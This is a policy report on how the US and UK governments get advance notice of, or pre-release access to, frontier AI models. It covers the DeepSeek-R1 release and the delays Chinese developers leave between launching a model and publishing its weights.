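# Frontier-level AI releases from developers outside government notice arrangements

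## What governments are told before a model is released, and by whom

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few of the companies that build them, nearly all American, let the US or British government examine a new model before its public release. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, according to a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. As far as anyone has disclosed, officials in Washington and London had no early access to Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July 2026. That release shook investors' confidence that the American lead in AI would last, according to The Straits Times' *China’s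 open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

The American counterpart of UK AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It too has agreements that give it early access to new models, but outsiders rarely learn which models it has examined. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first of those agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

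### Weights, access and approval

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells use of the model through a chat service or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model on the provider's computers. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. An open-weight release requires less disclosure than full open source. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) notes that the developer need not publish the training data, the complete code or the training procedure.

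The difference between open and closed models matters most to a government after release. If officials find a dangerous flaw in a closed model, they can ask its developer to restrict it or switch it off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because other people already have copies and can change them. The Russian-language article *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026) concludes that, for open-weight models, testing before release matters more than any attempt at restriction afterwards.

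What a government gets before release also varies. Advance notice is information about a coming model, such as its expected release date and abilities. Pre-release access lets the government test the model. With either one, the developer still decides whether and when to release it. Release approval would give that decision to the government, but none of the arrangements described here formally requires it.

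A notice arrangement is any agreement, voluntary framework or law under which a developer gives a government advance notice or pre-release access. A participating developer gives notice or access to the US or British government. An outside developer has no such arrangement with either government, even if it has duties to its own authorities, as Chinese developers do under their country's registration rules. This report focuses on outside developers' frontier-level models, which are at or within a few months of the best publicly known capability, either overall or in a particular field such as cyber operations.

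### The agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American agreements in 2024, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements' central term gave NIST access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release. The word "major" leaves some room to dispute which models count, and the agreements did not cover other frontier companies.

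By May 2026 both companies had renegotiated their agreements, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month. In June the government was pressing Meta to join. Sabah's *ABD'den Meta'ya denetim baskısı*, relaying Reuters, described Meta as the only large company without a voluntary sharing agreement. Meta replied that it would sign soon, which Hale (2026) also reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. It is not publicly clear whether it did.

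CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds that the order has little immediate legal effect. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report raised concerns about the centre's independence. The request matters more to developers than the name change, because a company that hands over an unreleased model has reason to care who reads the results.

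UK AISI, set up in 2023, relies on developers to give it models voluntarily, and it has built close ties with the leading American laboratories. De Zoete's letter claimed pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, but Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, its latest model at the time. A developer can therefore participate in general and still withhold a particular model, so testers see less than a list of signatories suggests.

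Even a thorough test before launch is incomplete, because the risk of a model in use depends partly on the networks it is allowed to reach, the tools its developer or customer connects to it, and the data it can read. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* makes this point about federal testing, and it also applies to British testing.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that added a second American channel, separate from CAISI's agreements. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals mostly with defending government computer systems. Section 3 covers new models and gave the agencies 60 days to set up a procedure.

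As a first step, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The test considers only cyber capability, so a model that gave unusual help with biological weapons but had modest hacking skills would not meet it.

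The rest of the procedure depends on developers coming forward. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". A dispute before the signing had shortened this window. The government must protect the model's confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, aiming to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

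As worded, the window ends when the first outside partners get the model, though press accounts often describe it as the 30 days before public release. A developer that releases in stages might reach the public weeks or months after those partners get access. For a developer that publishes to everybody at once, the two dates would be the same.

The section ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. It refers to "AI developers" without mentioning nationality, so on its face a Chinese or French company could use the procedure. CAISI barely features in the order. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, appears only among the officials to consult, and the order does not specify how the new channel should fit with the agreements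 CAISI already had.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch its errors. It also objects that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. It concedes that the extra layer would take time, and only 30 days are available.

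Because of this secrecy, developers also cannot tell from public information whether their models are covered. An American company can ask, but an outside developer could do so only by discussing an unreleased product with American security agencies, which few Chinese firms would want to do. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know when they are under review. This seems to give up little secrecy, since a rough screen need not reveal the tests.

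### The framework of August 2026

The administration finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but declined to publish it. CBS News reported an official's confirmation on 3 August in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The same day, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would begin to use the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). No report of its publication seems to have appeared by early December.

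Public knowledge of the rules comes from people who attended or heard about a closed White House meeting on 4 August. Staff of Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI discussed the rules there with officials, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. In the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reported that under the framework the government asks for a model only if it is closed, American and at the state of the art in cybersecurity and hacking. His sources thought the framework would most likely apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and might not apply to SpaceX (which now owns xAI) or Meta. They also expected companies and officials to disagree about what "state of the art" means.

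The framework exempts open-weight models, both American and Chinese. This is a large gap, since open-weight models, unlike the closed models the government does see early, cannot be withdrawn after release. One argument for the exemption is that Chinese open models typically trail the best American ones, as The Straits Times reports, so a test aimed at the most dangerous cyber capabilities might lose little by omitting them for now. The administration also wants to encourage American open models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued that the framework should stay flexible, and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of completing its process.

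The first part of that case holds only while open models stay behind, and officials appear to know it. On 12 August Wired reported a plan to include open models in the testing once they reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with changes expected in the following months. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза*, which relays the report, stresses that this was only a plan and that it remained unclear how it would work for developers from other countries. Even if the plan goes ahead, it would only invite developers to take part, and a foreign developer could decline with little consequence.

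### American testers first

The two governments' claims on the same models conflicted in September 2026. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official later confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

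Anthropic seems to have complied with the White House's request. It said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which gives the fullest account of Politico's story, adds that the company was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. Anthropic would not comment on the request, so the request probably led to the restriction, but this is unproven. UK AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra is still compatible with the policy if American agencies had examined the model first.

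On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the president's representatives nor the two companies had responded to Reuters by then. Two days later Conner still considered it an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The episode showed that UK AISI's early access depends on US policy and that it can do little about this, because most of the models it sees early belong to companies that answer first to the US government.

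### Voluntary for everyone

These arrangements are legally voluntary for both American and foreign developers. No law requires a company to sign an agreement with CAISI or give UK AISI access, and the order sets no penalty for declining, though the EU and some US states have laws of their own. On 4 August, five Democratic senators asked the president to work with Congress on legislation that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models.

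Several critics think the word "voluntary" is misleading. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this objection, and some evidence supports it. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

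Both interventions came before the framework was finished, so they are limited evidence of how it works in practice. But they show that the White House can get an American company to comply without a licensing law. A Chinese company with no agreement to protect and no American officials to placate is under far less pressure of this kind. The two companies are in the same legal position, and they behave differently because the American one has more to lose by refusing.

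Other recent commitments cover safety controls and incident reporting, but not notice to the government before a release. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes terms that call for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and a board oversight committee, but not for telling the government about a coming model. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting in December the companies agreed to have the team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. The president's AI task force also said on 9 October that developers must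 report security incidents with their models, but those reports reach the government only after an incident.

### Inside and outside

The table sorts developers by their arrangements with the two governments. Signing the accord or attending the August meeting does not count as an arrangement. "Unconfirmed" means that the public evidence does not show whether a developer has one.

| Developer | Position | Evidence |
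|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Inside | 2024 agreement with NIST, since renegotiated; Mint reports that UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release |
| Anthropic | Inside, though UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2024 agreement with NIST, since renegotiated; Mint reports the gap in British access |
| Google DeepMind | Inside | Agreement with CAISI, May 2026; Ramkumar names Google among the companies the August framework is likeliest to affect |
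| Microsoft | Inside | Agreement with CAISI, May 2026 |
| xAI | Inside | Agreement with CAISI, May 2026; according to Ramkumar, the August framework might not reach its owner, SpaceX |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | Sabah relays its promise in June 2026 to sign soon; its open Llama models are exempt from the August framework |
| Nvidia | Open models outside the August framework; otherwise unconfirmed | The Business Times gives its Nemotron models as an example of the exempt kind |
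| Amazon | Unconfirmed | Absent from the accord's six signatories as Infosecurity Magazine lists them, which does not settle its position with CAISI or UK AISI |
| Mistral | Outside the August framework; otherwise unconfirmed | A French company, while the framework covers only American models by Ramkumar's account |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot | Outside | The Straits Times names both in its report that the August framework spares Chinese open-weight models |
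| Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi | Open-weight models outside the August framework; otherwise unconfirmed | The exemption that The Straits Times reports applies to Chinese open-weight models generally |

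## DeepSeek-R1 and the signs that preceded it

DeepSeek, a start-up based in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. No public record shows that it told the American or British government beforehand. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more market value in a day than any other company in history, and the White House was looking into the security implications. But DeepSeek had publicly disclosed a good deal about its work over the previous two months, which gave the two governments some warning.

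### Two months of announcements

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, which helps most with mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. On 20 November DeepSeek released a rival, R1-Lite-Preview, on its chat website. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests and promised that open-source models and an API were "coming soon". The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* pointed out that DeepSeek gave no date for them.

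These claims were specific enough to check. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that DeepSeek's preview scored 52.5% on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. DeepSeek's model also led on a broader mathematics test and, narrowly, on competitive programming, but trailed on graduate-level science questions, practical coding and logic puzzles.

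In December DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1, with its weights and a long paper. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) but uses only 37 billion of them on any one piece of text. The paper also mentioned R1, weeks before anyone outside DeepSeek could use it. DeepSeek had improved V3's reasoning by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, using "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models" as the source. A careful reader could have concluded by the new year that DeepSeek already had a reasoning model good enough to help train its main product.

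On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1's website version, API, paper and full weights, along with six smaller models, all at once (DeepSeek, 2025). The licence lets anyone alter the model and sell the result.

The paper also gave other developers much of the training method. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from V3's base model and set it problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and simple rules scored them, mainly on whether the final answer was correct. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with the strength of each adjustment based on how many standard deviations the attempt's score was from the average for the 16. The researchers gave the model no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the finished R1, they added some human-edited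 examples and further rounds of training, partly because the early version mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read.

### R1 beside OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, the full successor to o1-preview. Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, and the table gives some of their results. Newer models have long since overtaken both models.

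| Test | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, % correct) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, % correct) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, % solved) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (software engineering, % correct) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, % correct) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
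| SimpleQA (factual questions, % correct) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China. The two companies may therefore have tested under different conditions, so a gap of about a point means little. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but was well behind on factual recall. Some outside evidence also suggests that R1 was close to o1. On the ranking site Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. By 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in the site's style-corrected ranking. DeepSeek did not choose the voters, though their votes measure what people like more than what a model can do.

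Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, said that DeepSeek had stunned government and industry, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. The Washington Times presents R1 as a challenge to that estimate, but the release dates roughly fit it. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, a little over four months. The R1-Lite preview came out only ten weeks after o1-preview, although it matched o1-preview on a narrower range of tests.

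DeepSeek-R1's capabilities surprised people who thought Chinese developers were far behind, but they were much less surprising to anyone who had tried the November preview. Institutional Investor described DeepSeek as an "open secret to many" that still blindsided the American industry and the markets.

### What the $5.6 million covered

In the V3 paper, DeepSeek estimated that training the model cost $5.576 million, the figure that caught the public's attention. It multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Almost all of the total, $5.328 million, was for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Teaching V3 to handle longer documents cost another $238,000, and the final stage of training cost $10,000.

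The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. Because the total is based on chip hours, it also omits salaries and the cost of serving users. It does not show what DeepSeek paid for its cluster of 2,048 chips, since the rental price was an assumption.

The figure was not the cost of R1 either. Guo and colleagues put the extra training for R1 at $294,000 in a revised version of their paper, but that number does not seem to have been public when the market fell. Adding the two gives about $5.9 million, with the same omissions. The sum probably also omits the cost of making the R1-series model used in V3's final stage of training.

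Many people nonetheless compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American laboratories. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen rejected the comparison of $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms were said to need. In any country, a final training run costs less than a research programme.

DeepSeek's efficiency was still impressive. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market as a weakened H100 that complied with the American export controls of October 2022, which limited processing power and the speed of links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by having the chips compute while data was still travelling between them. They also saved computing power by using less precise arithmetic and activating only part of the model at a time. As CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*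 explains, the usual view in Washington had been that huge computing budgets gave American firms a decisive lead. A strong model trained on a modest number of weakened chips undermined that view, even with the missing costs added back.

Officials and investors who were shocked by DeepSeek's costs in late January were mostly reacting to a figure that had been public in the V3 paper since December. According to Institutional Investor, Andrew Carr, chief scientist of an American animation start-up, had told the Financial Times in mid-2024 that an earlier DeepSeek model rivalled models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic at lower cost.

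### The market fall

Over the weekend after the release, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's download chart. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86%, erasing $589 billion in market value, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Nolan (2025), writing for Fortune, put the fall across American stocks at $1 trillion. Investors feared that developers would need fewer advanced chips than expected. Nvidia called R1 an "excellent AI advancement".

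R1 had been available for a week when the market fell, and V3 for a month. The obvious change over the weekend was the number of people using the app and talking about it. Investors can take a while to notice something, so the date of the fall is a poor guide to when the information became available. The fall is also a poor guide to danger. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) observed that, beyond the economic damage, the security consequences were unclear.

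### Washington and London

On the day of the fall, Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry and added that cheaper methods could be good for the United States. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that the administration appeared to have been "blindsided". On 28 January, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the National Security Council was looking into the matter. The Navy told its members the same day not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", TechNode (2025) reported. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said intellectual property theft was possible, according to Reuters' *White House evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security* (2025).

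On 29 January the House China Select Committee (2025) wrote to the National Security Advisor, asking him to consider the H20, an Nvidia chip that the export controls did not cover, in a review of those controls. Trump had ordered the review on the day of R1's release. These first responses dealt with staff use of the app, suspected copying and chip sales. None tested what R1 could do if misused, and CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models only months later.

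The British response was calmer. The News Agents described the government as "excited" by DeepSeek. On 10 February, Baroness Chapman's written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called using DeepSeek "a personal choice" and advised the public to be alert to the risks of any new model. The same day, Dame Diana Johnson (2025) responded to a question about a ban for Home Office staff by pointing to the government's existing security policies.

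*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* cites DeepSeek as proof of how sudden and unpredictable innovation can be. At the conference, on 14 February, Kyle also announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, as he told a parliamentary committee by letter (Kyle, 2025). Lord Vallance gave the clearest statement on testing on 26 February, when he was asked about the risk from DeepSeek. He said that the institute tests advanced systems "wherever they come from, and whether open or closed" (*National Security*, 2025). This is a statement of policy and not a finding about R1, but R1's open weights meant that the institute could test it without asking anyone.

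The Cipher Brief says it is hard to establish how much American intelligence agencies knew about DeepSeek before V3 and R1 came out, because most of their work is classified. It cites reports that some Pentagon employees used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. Their use of it does not show that anyone had assessed where DeepSeek was heading. No public document seems to show an American agency warning of R1 before its release, and there seems to be no public evidence either way about British agencies.

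Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, but this is weak evidence that nobody had warned them. A warning can go unread, particularly in the last weeks of an administration. Politicians may also have reasons to sound surprised, and Leavitt used the occasion to accuse the previous administration of having "sat on its hands".

### Signs that need no notice

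A government without advance notice has several other ways to learn that a model is coming. Research papers are the easiest to use. DeepSeek disclosed the size of the base model, the chips used to train it and the existence of the R1 series in its V3 paper, about a month before R1's release. However, papers seldom give a release date, and they may cover dangerous abilities late or not at all. DeepSeek's announcement of R1 covered benchmarks, licensing and prices. In their revised paper, which appeared long after the weights became public, Guo and colleagues include a safety report and acknowledge that people could trick R1 into producing workable plans for making explosives, and that further training could weaken its safeguards. A developer can also hold its paper back until launch, as DeepSeek did with R1's.

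A preview model gives better evidence, because officials can try it. DeepSeek released R1-Lite two months before R1 and explicitly promised open models. But R1-Lite scored 52.5% on AIME and R1 scored 79.8%, so a government that relied on the preview would have expected a much weaker model. Officials who test a preview on a Chinese company's website may also reveal their concerns to that company through their questions about hacking or weapons.

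Public code repositories can show that a release is near. Engineers often add support for a new model to shared software before launch so that users can run it on the first day. In March 2025, for example, Alibaba developers proposed code for the company's Qwen3 models in a public library run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, about a month before releasing them. Such code can reveal a model's design and sometimes its approximate size, but not how capable it is, and a company may never release a version that appears in the code. R1 would probably have left little trace of this kind, because it reused V3's design, which was already public.

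Developers also test unreleased models on ranking sites under invented names. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared on Chatbot Arena as "gpt2-chatbot" variants in the weeks before its launch in May 2024. Such an entry gives observers a rough idea of a model's general ability days or weeks before release, if they can work out who developed it, which is hard. They can learn almost nothing about cyber or biological risks from visitors' votes. R1 seems to have joined the ranking only after its release, so this sign would not have helped in January.

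Tracking chips and data centres through export records, company accounts and satellite images can suggest, months or years ahead, how large a model a developer could train. This is much less useful for a model like R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months. According to Guo and colleagues, the two main stages of reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 used 512 chips for 278 hours, or less than 12 days. Outside observers probably could not have detected so small a job.

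Even after the release, Washington was unsure which chips mattered. The House China Select Committee wrote that DeepSeek's model had used the H20 extensively, while DeepSeek's papers describe training on the H800. Both could be true, since a company may train a model on one chip and serve users with another. But the two accounts point to different export controls, and a government that tracked only one of the chips would have had incomplete information.

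Suspected distillation can also provide a warning, because the company whose model is being copied may see unusual traffic on its API. In late January 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. If the researchers were right, this sign appeared several months before R1, though the public heard of it only after the release. It would have suggested that somebody was training a model, but not how large the model was or when it would be released. A company that reports such activity also has a commercial interest in the accusation.

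When the programmer Simon Willison first asked V3 what it was, in December 2024, it replied that it was based on OpenAI's GPT-4 architecture. An outsider cannot tell from that reply whether it resulted from deliberate distillation or from ordinary web data. Guo and colleagues write that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that they did not deliberately include such material in the last phase of pre-training.

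Intelligence collection could in principle supply information that all these sources lack, including a planned release date or the results of a company's internal tests of dangerous abilities. The White House asked for more of it in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan directs the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. It also asks CAISI to assess the capabilities of adversaries' AI systems, the use of foreign AI in the American economy and the state of international competition, and to look for hidden vulnerabilities in those systems. To enforce export controls, the Commerce Department is to work with intelligence officials to find where chips are being diverted. Much of this work concerns models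 that are already in use, and the plan does not specify how long before a release anyone should have a warning.

Spying on another government may not be enough either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, judges that people around the world had underestimated Chinese AI before DeepSeek's success, and that many officials in Beijing had probably made the same mistake. If he is right, an agency with excellent sources in Chinese ministries could still have missed R1. It would have needed sources close to DeepSeek or analysts who tried its products.

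### Missing information and unused information

Just before R1's release, governments without secret sources did not know the release date or R1's final scores, and they had not tested whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. Advance notice would have given them the date, but they would have needed pre-release access to run that test before the weights became public.

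It was public knowledge that DeepSeek had a reasoning model that rivalled o1-preview in mathematics and had promised to release open models of that kind. It had also published V3's weights and reported how little it had spent on training them. From December, the American and British institutes could have run their own tests on V3, and officials could have told ministers that an open reasoning model was likely within months. They may have done some of this in private, but their governments' statements in late January showed no sign of it.

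The signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. DeepSeek was one of many developers making claims in late 2024, and companies tend to publish favourable test results. Picking out the claims that matter takes people who read Chinese technical papers, try new models within days and have someone senior to report to. With a notice arrangement, officials would have known when R1 was coming, but they would still have needed those people to judge what it meant.

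## How outside developers release their models

DeepSeek released R1 as a service and as downloadable weights on the same day, so by the time governments could try the finished model, anyone could already copy it. Several Chinese developers now sell access to their largest models through an app or an API first, then publish the weights days or weeks later, often on a date they announce at launch. No government negotiated this gap, called the release interval, but it gives officials some time to try a model before its release becomes irreversible.

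### Release dates since late 2025

The table uses American dates where Chinese reports differ by a day. "Pending" describes the position in early December 2026.

| Model (developer) | Launch | Weights promised for | Weights published | Interval | Stated reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | Launch | At launch | None | No delay |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
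| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | By 14 June 2026 | Unconfirmed | 16 June | At least 2 days | None known |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 27 July | 11 days | None known |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August 2026 | Two weeks after launch | About 28 August | About 14 days | Testing and strengthening of safety controls |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October 2026 | By 4 November | 4 November | 12 days | None known |
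| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | 23 November 2026 | No date | Pending | Open | Unfinished safety measures |
| MiniMax M4 (MiniMax) | 3 December 2026 | "Within a few weeks" | Pending | Open | Internal and third-party safety reviews |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | By early December 2026 | No known promise | None known | Does not apply | Apparently kept closed |

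Kimi K2 Thinking followed R1's pattern, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* described it as open-source from the start. Gaps between a model's launch and the release of its weights appear in the summer of 2026. On 14 June, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) described GLM-5.2's weights as still to come, and CAISI (2026) dates their release to 16 June. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported Kimi K3's launch and the promised date for its weights. On 27 July, Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) recorded that Moonshot had released them as promised.

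The date Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights is less certain. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that NIST puts the release on 14 August and the weights two weeks later. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) also gives a gap of about two weeks, so 28 August is an estimate based on the launch date. The dates for Kimi K3.1 Pro are firmer. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* places the launch on 23 October and the weights on 4 November. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, which uses Chinese time, gives 24 October and 5 November. Both put the weights 12 days after the launch.

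The release dates of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 4 are unconfirmed, so neither model can yet count as an example of either pattern. Even a confirmed date might mislead for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Z.ai compared its own model with a version labelled "DeepSeek-V4 Pro-0813", where "0813" apparently means 13 August, which suggests that DeepSeek revises the model under the same name.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with strict cybersecurity measures, according to 72news.ru's *Китайская MiniMax выпустила ИИ-модель M4 на 2,74 трлн параметров* (2026). There seem to be no later reports of downloadable weights, and Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. A closed flagship has no interval between launch and weight release to measure, but Alibaba still releases the weights of smaller models. It released those of Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese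 chips as domestic computing advances*. Z.ai also released the weights of its smaller GLM-5.3-Flash on launch day, so delays seem to affect mainly the largest models.

The wait between a model's release and the release of its weights may also be getting longer. MiniMax released its previous flagship, M3, in June, and Modular's *Day Zero* (2026) dates the weights to 12 June, so that wait was at most 11 days. MiniMax expects a wait of a few weeks for M4. The evidence is a handful of releases from three companies, and the next release could easily break the pattern.

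### Why the weights come later

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, gave the most explicit safety reason for delaying a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai said it would use the delay to test the model and strengthen its controls. It also said it would release GLM-5.4's weights only after completing its safety measures, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化* (2026). Some Chinese researchers want such a step to become standard for all open models.

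Safety is probably not the only reason for delaying the release of weights. Until the weights are public, customers have to buy access from the developer or a partner. Afterwards, any company with enough chips can offer the same model. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* describes the launch of GLM-5.4 as a toll, with safety as the official argument. Moonshot held back Kimi K3's weights for 11 days without any known safety reason, which gives this interpretation some support.

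But Moonshot could not take full advantage of those 11 days. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports. A company short of chips may gain from letting others run its model, and it can also charge them for doing so. K3.1 Pro's licence requires a business that sells the model as a service and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

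A developer's reason for delaying a release matters to a government that hopes to rely on the delay. A delay for safety testing should last as long as the tests take, but a developer that delays to earn revenue will wait only while it is profitable, and a rival's release could end the delay within days.

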